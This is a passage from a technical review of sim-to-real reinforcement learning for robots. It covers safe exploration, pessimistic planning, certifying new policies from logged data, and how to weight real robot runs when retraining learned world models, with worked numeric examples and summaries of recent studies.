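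Most of the tests' lead over recalibration in this fleet came from reaching the right orders sooner. The visited pairs didn't determine the demand mix, since their rank was 2 and the rank condition requires 3. But of the mixes that fitted the data, the one closest to the original led to the same orders as the true mix in all 20 states, so recalibration was heading for the right orders too. The comparison is weaker evidence about errors that on-policy data would never correct, where theory gives tests their clearest advantage.

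The simulator helped decide whether to test, but not which test to run. SEP ranks possible tests by simulated gain, and a version that drew tests at random from the same list did about as well after broad hidden shifts, with a median gain of 73 percent compared with 72 percent for SEP. Without a shift, the random version lost 3 percent and SEP lost 1 percent. SEP lost less because it ran only tests with a positive simulated gain, and so did less testing.

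Several features of the study favour the tests. The researchers tuned SEP on nine scenarios from each family, but gave each exploring strategy a single setting for all families, and they chose the settings for upper confidence bounds in the family where shifts were narrow and mistakes cost little. A more cautious Thompson sampler might have avoided much of its 95 percent loss. The main comparison also replaced random sales with their averages. In an earlier version of the study with random sales and only 27 machines, chance variation helped recalibration escape poor orders, and the tests' lead was only 0.8 to 4.5 percent. With 27 machines and average sales, the lead fell from 25 percent after a permanent shift to 2 percent when the shift reversed every 256 days. These results come from one simulated system, so the boundaries between the cases may lie elsewhere in a real one.

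### When one wrong action is final

The researchers also gave each strategy a starting balance of 30 days' profit and charged a daily fee equal to 90 percent of average profit. A strategy went bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative balance. With 27 machines, narrow shifts and expensive mistakes, upper confidence bounds went bankrupt in 86 percent of runs and Thompson sampling in 41 percent, compared with 14 percent for the original policy and 7 percent for recalibration. An average over time does not show this risk, because a bankrupt operator never collects the later gains meant to cover the cost of exploration.

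If a single action can end the run, no learner can guarantee low regret. Suppose the ramp either earns 10 points a trip forever or collapses on the first trip and destroys the robot, and nothing observed in the corridor indicates which. Let x be the average share of the N trips that remain when the robot first tries the ramp, counting that trip and counting zero if it never tries. If the ramp is bad, the robot loses 8 points on each remaining trip. If the ramp is good, it loses 2 points on each trip before the first attempt. The regret is therefore at least

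- 8 · x · N if the ramp is bad
- 2 · (1 − x) · N if the ramp is good

Raising x lowers the second figure and increases the first. They are equal when x is 0.2, at 1.6 points per trip, so every learner has a regret of at least 1.6 · N in one of the two cases, or 1,600 points over 1,000 trips. More patience doesn't help, because the robot can't learn anything about the ramp until it makes the trip that may destroy it. Methods like R-max avoid this problem only by assuming that the robot survives its mistakes and can try again.

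Any guarantee requires a compromise. The operator can compare the robot with only those policies that never take such risks, which excludes any policy that uses the good ramp. Alternatively, the operator can rely on outside knowledge, such as an engineer's load test, or spread the risk across a fleet.

Following the simulator's best policy is not a safe alternative. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example in which the simulator's shortest path to the goal crosses a state that is unrecoverable in reality. The simulator's best policy takes this path and fails completely.

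### Exploring within safety limits

Methods for safe exploration usually treat safety separately from reward. They give each step a safety cost, such as 1 for entering a hazardous area, and look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit. A learner can exceed this limit in a simulator without doing damage, but a real robot has to stay within it while still learning where the hazards are.

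*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Krause, 2017) takes an approach from control theory. It uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to an energy, that falls as the controller brings the system back to its target. If the method can confirm from its statistical model that this number falls throughout a region, the system can collect data there without leaving the region. The data make the model more precise, so the method can then certify a larger region. In the experiment, the method learned to balance a simulated pendulum without ever letting it fall.

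The proof assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly enough for data from one state to limit what can happen in nearby ones. The collapsing ramp example lacked this kind of outside knowledge. The assumption also means that exploration expands outwards from a region already known to be safe. A good region on the far side of a dangerous one may stay out of reach, in which case the simulator's errors there will persist.

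Other methods use several simulators. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) samples a finite set of possible dynamics and requires each policy to meet the safety limit in all of them. *SafeAPT* (2022) trains varied policies in simulation and records each one's simulated reward and safety. On the real robot, it runs the policy with the highest expected safe improvement, updates its estimates of real reward and safety, and chooses again. Both methods depend on their simulators containing the hazard in some form. If no sampled model allows the ramp to collapse, the safety limit won't keep the robot off it. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) likewise note in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* that earlier methods for transferring a safe agent required the real system to preserve the safety-related dynamics, which it often doesn't.

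A simulator that predicts success well can still predict accidents poorly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three robot policies in matched simulated and real scenes, with 30 runs in each of 12 conditions. Success rates in simulation and reality correlated at 0.91, but rates of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. The same kinds of accident occurred in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but simulation didn't predict how often they happened in reality. With 30 runs per condition, random variation may explain part of the mismatch.

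Measuring the rate of rare accidents takes far more data. If a thousand runs pass without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an accident. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore calls for repeated exposure rather than a single successful demonstration. It also recommends reporting safety together with capability, because a robot can avoid accidents by refusing every task.

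Safety limits can also block useful exploration, especially if the robot has to learn the limits from data. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce this interference. Its safety layer scales down only actions that move the robot toward a constraint, so the robot can move away from the edge of the permitted region at full speed. It still can't test states outside that region.

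### Avoiding untested states

Pessimistic planning avoids exploration and assigns each course of action the lowest value consistent with the data. If these lower bounds are valid, the robot's policy performs at least as well as predicted. An untested ramp gets the lowest possible value, so the robot stays in the corridor whether the ramp is excellent or about to collapse.

Pessimism makes the robot safer, but it creates the kind of error that on-policy data can't remove. In the earlier breakdown of regret into three differences, a pessimistic planner never overrates the deployed policy, but its regret can be as large as the amount by which it underrates the best policy. An optimistic planner's regret comes from overrating the deployed policy, which deployment does correct.

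Good existing data can limit the damage. After 1,000 corridor trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives the corridor a lower bound of 7.14 points. If an old log contains 16 ramp trips that averaged 10, the ramp's lower bound is 3.2, and the robot stays in the corridor. It would switch if the log held about 90 such trips. A pessimistic planner can use ramp trips that someone else made, but it will never make them itself.

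*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to safety. It trains a policy in many simulators with randomly varied parameters and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the simulators' predictions disagree. To stay within the cost limit, the policy has to avoid such states or visit them rarely. The paper reports that the method kept two kinds of real robot safe while maintaining strong performance. Exploring agents are rewarded for the same disagreement that is penalized here, so this policy learns to avoid the states whose data would most improve the simulator.

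The guarantee assumes a bound on the distance between the real dynamics and the simulators' dynamics (As et al., problem setting). If all the simulators omit the same hazard, they agree, so the penalty is zero. The operator then needs real data to know whether the bound holds.

### Certifying a new policy with old data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that doesn't assume the simulator is accurate. It starts with a safe policy that is already running, called the baseline. The operator trains a candidate policy in simulation and estimates its real-world safety cost using only the baseline's records. The candidate replaces the baseline only if an upper confidence bound on this cost is below the limit.

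The estimate reweights the baseline's records. If the baseline takes the ramp on 10 percent of trips and the candidate would take it on 20 percent, each recorded ramp trip counts double and each corridor trip counts 0.8/0.9 (about 0.89) times. In longer tasks, the weights of successive actions multiply. Twenty actions that each count double give one run a weight of about a million, and the estimate becomes useless. Candidates therefore have to stay close to the baseline, which the operator can encourage by penalising differences from it during training.

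With a 5 percent error rate per test, repeated testing would eventually let an unsafe policy through. Tangri and Calliess therefore fix a total error allowance for all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test uses half of the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the sum never exceeds the total. They prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within the allowance, plus any doubt about the initial policy's safety, no matter how many updates follow. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it produces candidates that fail or need more data to pass.

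Dejavu was tested on three benchmarks: a running robot with a speed limit, navigation around hazards, and a walk across an icy lake. A second simulator served as the target system in place of the real world, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe. However, SPiDR used no data from the target system, while Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps, so the comparison isn't entirely even. An older method that also tests candidates on logged data was safe but hardly improved on its initial policy. A method that learned directly in the target system earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that broke the safety limit. Dejavu's guarantee also assumes independent runs and dynamics that don't change, so it doesn't cover the drifting demand in the vending-machine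 study.

The cost limit applies to an average, so a policy that destroys one robot in 1,000 could still pass. The method also can't certify any action the baseline never takes. If the baseline always uses the corridor, its records contain no ramp trips to reweight. If it uses the ramp on 1 percent of trips, the operator might certify a policy that uses it on 2 percent, then one that uses it on 4 percent, and so on. But the operator has to run the 1 percent policy to get data that could show it is safe, so the first trips up the ramp happen without a certificate.

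## How new data are built into learned world models

The warehouse robot's first trips up the ramp provide the data that the simulator lacked, but the operator still has to build them into the simulator. If the simulator keeps a separate estimate for each route, the operator adds the new outcomes to the ramp's average. A neural world model instead makes all its predictions with the same weights, so the effect of the new data depends on how often training samples them and what other data it samples.

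### The steps of an update

Many recent systems improve a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The world model is usually a video generator that predicts the next images from the current ones and the robot's actions. A typical round has five steps.

1. Run the current policy on the real robot and record images, actions and outcomes, including failures.
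2. Add these runs to the older data and decide how often training should draw from each group.
3. Train the world model further on the mixture.
4. Freeze the world model and let the policy act inside it. A reward model, or an extra output of the world model, judges whether each imagined run succeeds.
5. Update the policy on the imagined runs, often together with real ones, and return to step 1.

The imagined runs train the policy but normally not the world model. They contain no new information about the real system, so training the world model on them would only reinforce its existing predictions.

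### Five hundred transitions among a million

Suppose the training set holds a million old transitions, and the robot adds 500 from a table with a more slippery surface. After the same push, an object slides 5 cm on the old surface and 10 cm on the new one. Training makes 10,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 transitions. If the transitions are sampled uniformly, only about one batch in eight contains a new one.

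The table shows the result if the network can't tell the surfaces apart and so gives one answer for both. The answer with the lowest squared error is the average of 5 and 10, weighted by each group's share of the training draws.

| New data's share of draws | Draws per new transition | Draws per old transition | Predicted slide | Error on new surface | Error on old surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
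| 0.05% (equal probability) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 cm | 5.0 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 10% | 512 | 2.3 | 5.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 50% | 2,560 | 1.3 | 7.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
| 90% | 4,608 | 0.3 | 9.5 cm | 0.5 cm | 4.5 cm |

If training samples every transition with equal probability, the model effectively ignores the new data. A routine accuracy check is unlikely to reveal this, because an error of 5 cm on the new transitions raises the average error on a random sample of the whole data set by only 0.0025 cm.

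Weighting the new data heavily moves the model's error to the old surface, which researchers call forgetting. When the new data get 90 percent of the weight, training never uses about three quarters of the old transitions. Liu, Feng and colleagues similarly warn that video models may partly forget the general dynamics they learned from video when they train further on a small amount of robot data, and that their predictions then become blurry or inconsistent.

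A large network can usually fit both surfaces if the camera shows a difference between them and training lasts long enough. Weighting still matters because training time is limited. At a 90 percent weighting, training also repeats each new transition thousands of times, so the network may memorise the 500 examples without learning how the surface behaves in general.

Robot researchers therefore set the balance directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, collected 250 real runs per round, 50 for each of five kinds of task. Their world model had already trained on DROID, a public collection of robot data with about 95,000 runs. They minimise

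average error on new runs + λ · average error on DROID

Each term is an average over its own data set, so the weight λ sets the balance between new and old data regardless of how many runs each set contains. If λ is 1, a new run in the first round counts about 380 times as much as an old one. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead draw equally from the latest runs and the older data.

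An operator can also weight data by how unusual they are. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) begin training with common movements and gradually sample images that look unlike those from successful runs more often. This ordering slightly reduced the prediction error for five of six kinds of event, including slips and collisions, and slightly raised it for missed grasps.

No weighting rule can protect predictions for states missing from both the old and the new data, because those predictions change with the model's shared weights and no training data constrain them. In the pole-balancing experiment by Lambert and colleagues, training on the planner's own runs rapidly increased errors in other states. An operator can detect some of these errors by testing the model separately on each group of old data after every update, but only in states the old data cover.

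### Short and long imagined runs

MBPO (2019) is a well-known early version of the loop. It alternates between refitting a set of neural networks to the real data and updating the policy on short imagined runs that start from recorded real states. Like the restarts in SR2, short runs give prediction errors little time to build up, but they also keep the policy near recorded states.

Current robot systems use much larger models and retrain them less often. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes a shift from treating the learned model as a finished simulator to refining it with the policy's own runs. *WoVR* (2026) contrasts its infrequent retraining with the continual updates of older model-based methods. Computing time is one reason to retrain rarely. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), Liu, Bai and colleagues needed about four hours on eight H100 processors to adapt their world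 model to one task, and 25 to 35 hours to train the policy inside it.

Several of these systems also generate a whole task at a time instead of a short branch. In *World-VLA-Loop*, only the first image of an imagined run is real, and the world model generates the rest, about 220 frames for its simulated tasks. *VLAW* generates runs of up to 20 seconds from a recorded starting observation. Errors have more time to build up in longer runs. *WoVR*'s video prediction error rises from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512 on a standard measure of visual difference. *WoVR* therefore starts some of its imagined runs near critical moments in recorded runs, especially moments when the current policy fails, so that it doesn't have to predict everything that leads up to them.

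*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to long tasks. It divides packing a phone into four stages. Each imagined run starts from a recorded state at the beginning of one stage and has its own reward and time limit. Success on the real robot rose from 30 to 75 percent. The method needs recordings that reach every stage, so a policy that always fails at the first stage can't supply the starting states for the rest.

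Exploration inside the world model can itself cause errors. Zhou and colleagues found that overly random actions make the simulated arm jitter, which degrades the predicted video. They therefore add noise that stays coherent over a whole sequence of movements, so the policy can try different movements without the jitter.

### Weighting simulated data by their estimated error

An operator with a hand-built simulator and some real data can also leave the simulator unchanged and correct the simulated data. Suppose a ramp trip earns 20 points if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and trips succeed 25 percent of the time in the simulator but 50 percent in reality. The operator can weight each simulated outcome by its real probability divided by its simulated one. A success then counts 0.5/0.25 = 2 times and a failure 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 times. The weighted average reward is 0.25 · 2 · 20 = 10 points,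 which is the ramp's real value.

H2O, a method from 2022, estimates such ratios with classifiers trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. It also lowers the estimated value of simulated state-action pairs where the simulator seems to differ from the real world. Both corrections depend on relevant real data. Without any ramp trips, the classifiers have to extrapolate from corridor data, and the penalty may further lower the estimated value of a ramp that is already underrated.

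Recent work on robots applies the same principle to runs generated by a world model. Zhou and colleagues cite one method that gives less weight to rewards from runs that are probably inaccurate, and another that ties synthetic experience to real trajectories. These methods can stop a policy from learning to exploit successes that the world model wrongly predicts. However, the robot still has to act in the real world before anyone can learn what would have happened instead.

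Hybrid learning, which Song and colleagues analysed in 2023, combines a fixed set of earlier data with data the learner collects as it goes. Its guarantee requires the earlier data to cover a good policy, but not every policy the learner might try, because the learner's own runs cover those. Ross and Bagnell's half-and-half mixture uses the two kinds of data in the same way, so neither guarantee extends to the ramp if the earlier data contain only corridor trips.

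Researchers test hybrid methods on deliberately biased simulators, and Parikh and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues from 2024, among others, for this approach. Since the experimenters know what bias they introduced, they can measure how much of it a method removes, including in states the policy never visits. The benchmark needs to make some good routes look bad, because if it only makes bad routes look good, a learner that never explores will find most of the harmful errors by following its plan.

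### World models that predict success for failing actions

Robot world models are usually too optimistic at first because demonstrations mostly show people succeeding. A model trained on hundreds of good grasps and few misses tends to predict that the gripper will lift the cup even when the commanded movement would miss it. Liu, Bai and colleagues found this optimism particularly often in near-successes, where a small error in the movement makes the task fail.

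Guo and colleagues measured the problem with 50 recorded clips of the robot touching objects. They gave the world model each clip's first image and recorded actions, then compared its predicted outcome with the real one.

| Training data | Real failures predicted as successes | Real successes predicted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11 of 20 | 2 of 30 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own runs | 1 of 20 | 4 of 30 |

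The second model had more data as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the policy's own runs. Still, false successes fell sharply, which matters a great deal for a policy that learns from imagined successes. At these error rates, if the policy really succeeds half the time, 37 percent of its imagined successes are false before retraining and about 5 percent afterwards. If it succeeds only a tenth of the time, the figures are 84 and 34 percent. A weak policy therefore needs a more accurate world model than a strong one, because it fails more often and each failure is one the model can mistake for a success.

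The other kind of error went from 2 clips to 4, a change small enough to be chance. However, these errors are harder to correct, because the policy in *VLAW* trains only on runs that the reward model classifies as successful. If the world model wrongly predicts that a good movement will fail, the policy doesn't train on it and becomes less likely to try it on the real robot. The same pessimistic error keeps the warehouse robot off the ramp.

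The tasks in *VLAW* included stacking blocks, scooping food and wiping a whiteboard. After two rounds, the average success rate was 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's. A policy trained only on the successful real runs, with the same number of runs on the robot, finished 11.6 points lower, so most of the gain didn't depend on the world model.

Liu, Bai and colleagues trained a robot to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, exploiting the world model's poor predictions of the results of that movement. The researchers added real runs of this policy to the training data, which made the model more accurate about such movements, and the next policy pushed the cube more precisely.

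Each round started from the original policy, so the second-round gain didn't come from training the same policy for longer. On each of the two real tasks, the second policy succeeded in four more of its 30 trials than the first did. Chance could produce a difference of that size on either task alone.

Their results also suggest that failures close to success are especially useful. The world model predicted the right outcome in 90 percent of the tested real-world clips when its training data included such failures, and in 54 percent when they were left out. An imperfect policy produces many of these failures in ordinary use, so the operator doesn't have to create them deliberately.

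### Retraining that made the policy worse

Retraining doesn't always help. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce *VLAW* on a simulated task, using a different policy from the original. The success rate, measured over 100 trials each time, fell from 59 percent to 46 percent after one round and to 14 percent after two.

They traced the decline to the imagined runs. Some seemed to show progress only because of visual faults, such as a distorted arm or a vanishing gripper. Others looked realistic but didn't follow the commanded movements. In a related task, the world model showed the robot lifting a container and pouring out its contents, but the same commands in the simulator left the container standing. A policy that trains on such a run learns to repeat commands that don't work.

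The researchers then added two filters. One kept only imagined runs that seemed to make enough progress on the task, and the other checked whether the movement in the video matched the commands. They compared an existing world model trained on expert demonstrations with their own, WorldSync, which was also trained on failures, altered movements and other actions that experts wouldn't choose. Each round added 30 runs of the current policy and generated 3,000 imagined ones. Only 553 of WorldSync's imagined runs passed both filters in the first round, and 365 in the second.

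The table shows success rates for tasks with results after both rounds. The first two were on real robots and the others in simulation.

| System and task | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Bai and colleagues, placing a cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Liu, Bai and colleagues, pushing a cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| WorldSync with filters, emptying a container | 52% | 57% | 65% |
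| Expert-trained model with filters, emptying a container | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| Attempt to reproduce *VLAW*, rotating a QR code | 59% | 46% | 14% |

The expert-trained model also gave mixed results on four real tasks, even with the filters. It helped with two, left box packing at 40 percent, and lowered success at collecting pens from 72 to 64 percent. With WorldSync, box packing reached 60 percent and pen collection reached 88 percent. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the drop in pen collection means only two fewer successes.

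Both world models received further training on the current policy's runs under the same budget, but the expert-trained model still didn't reach WorldSync's level, perhaps because its original data were too narrow. The two models also differ in architecture and training objectives, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from the data. In a separate test with the same architecture and number of updates, adding the broader range of actions to the training data reduced the error in the arm's predicted path by 35 percent.

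### Accuracy away from the policy's own states

A retrained world model can predict the current policy's runs well and still be wrong about the results of other actions. The tests in *VLAW* don't measure those errors, because they replay clips of recorded robot runs. Liu, Feng and colleagues argue that models trained on the runs of particular policies often become much less accurate outside those runs.

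To measure such errors, researchers need to know what would have happened after an action that nobody took. Chen, Liu and colleagues get this information from a physics simulator, which stands in for reality and can replay any sequence of commands from the same starting point. Their test, WorldEcho, contains 1,750 action sequences across 50 tasks. Some come from experts, and the rest include slightly altered expert actions, expert actions replayed from the wrong starting state, a learned policy's actions, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements.

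All six world models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on actions that didn't come from experts. Their error, measured as the distance between the arm's predicted and true paths with a fixed penalty for visually broken predictions, rose by 2.2 to 4.8 cm, depending on the model. Training on a broader range of actions reduced the overall error in all six. However, this comparison is between training sets and doesn't follow one model through successive rounds of retraining, so it doesn't show whether those rounds make a model better or worse at predicting behavior unlike the current policy's.

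*PlayWorld* comes closer to a fair test of how to collect data. Yin, Mei and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on six hours of data from each of three sources: people demonstrating tasks, people moving objects around freely, and a robot playing on its own. During the robot's play, a vision-language model proposed tasks based on the scene, and a VLA tried to carry them out. Varying the wording of the instructions made the robot's behaviour more diverse.

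The researchers tested the models on more than 500 clips from over 20 other policies. The table shows each model's visual error (lower is better) and includes an additional model trained on 30 hours of robot play.

| Event in the clip | Demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
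| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With equal amounts of data, models trained on robot play had the lowest error for every kind of event. Their advantage over models trained on demonstrations was small for successes, which demonstrations cover well, and about 18 percent for missed grasps. The models trained on human data often predicted success when the real robot failed.

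More varied data weren't always better. When the researchers used the world models to predict the success rates of 18 policies, the model trained on human play did worst, and its images were often blurry. They suggest that people at play moved the robot in ways its policies never would. Predictions from the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates.

Policies trained inside the robot-play model improved their real success rates by up to 65 percent. But policies trained inside the demonstration model learned to exploit cases where it wrongly predicted success, and their real performance fell.

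These results favour broad data over demonstrations, but they don't compare broad data with runs of the policy being improved. *WoVR* gave every method the same 2,500 runs per group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that stood in for reality. Its own method collected 1,500 of them with the original policy and 1,000 with the improved one. Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent, while an earlier world-model method reached 50.9. But the methods also differed in their world models and in how they used imagined runs, so these results don't show how much the second batch of data helped. Liu, Feng and colleagues also gave the selection rules they compared equal budgets, but applied them to data that other policies had already collected in simulation.

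Among these robot studies, only *PlayWorld* changes who collects the real data while keeping the amount fixed. None of them gives the current policy and directed exploration equal time on a real robot, then tests both resulting world models in states that neither policy visited. Equal robot time would still require different amounts of human labor, because the robot in *PlayWorld* could play unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight, while a person has to control the robot throughout a demonstration.
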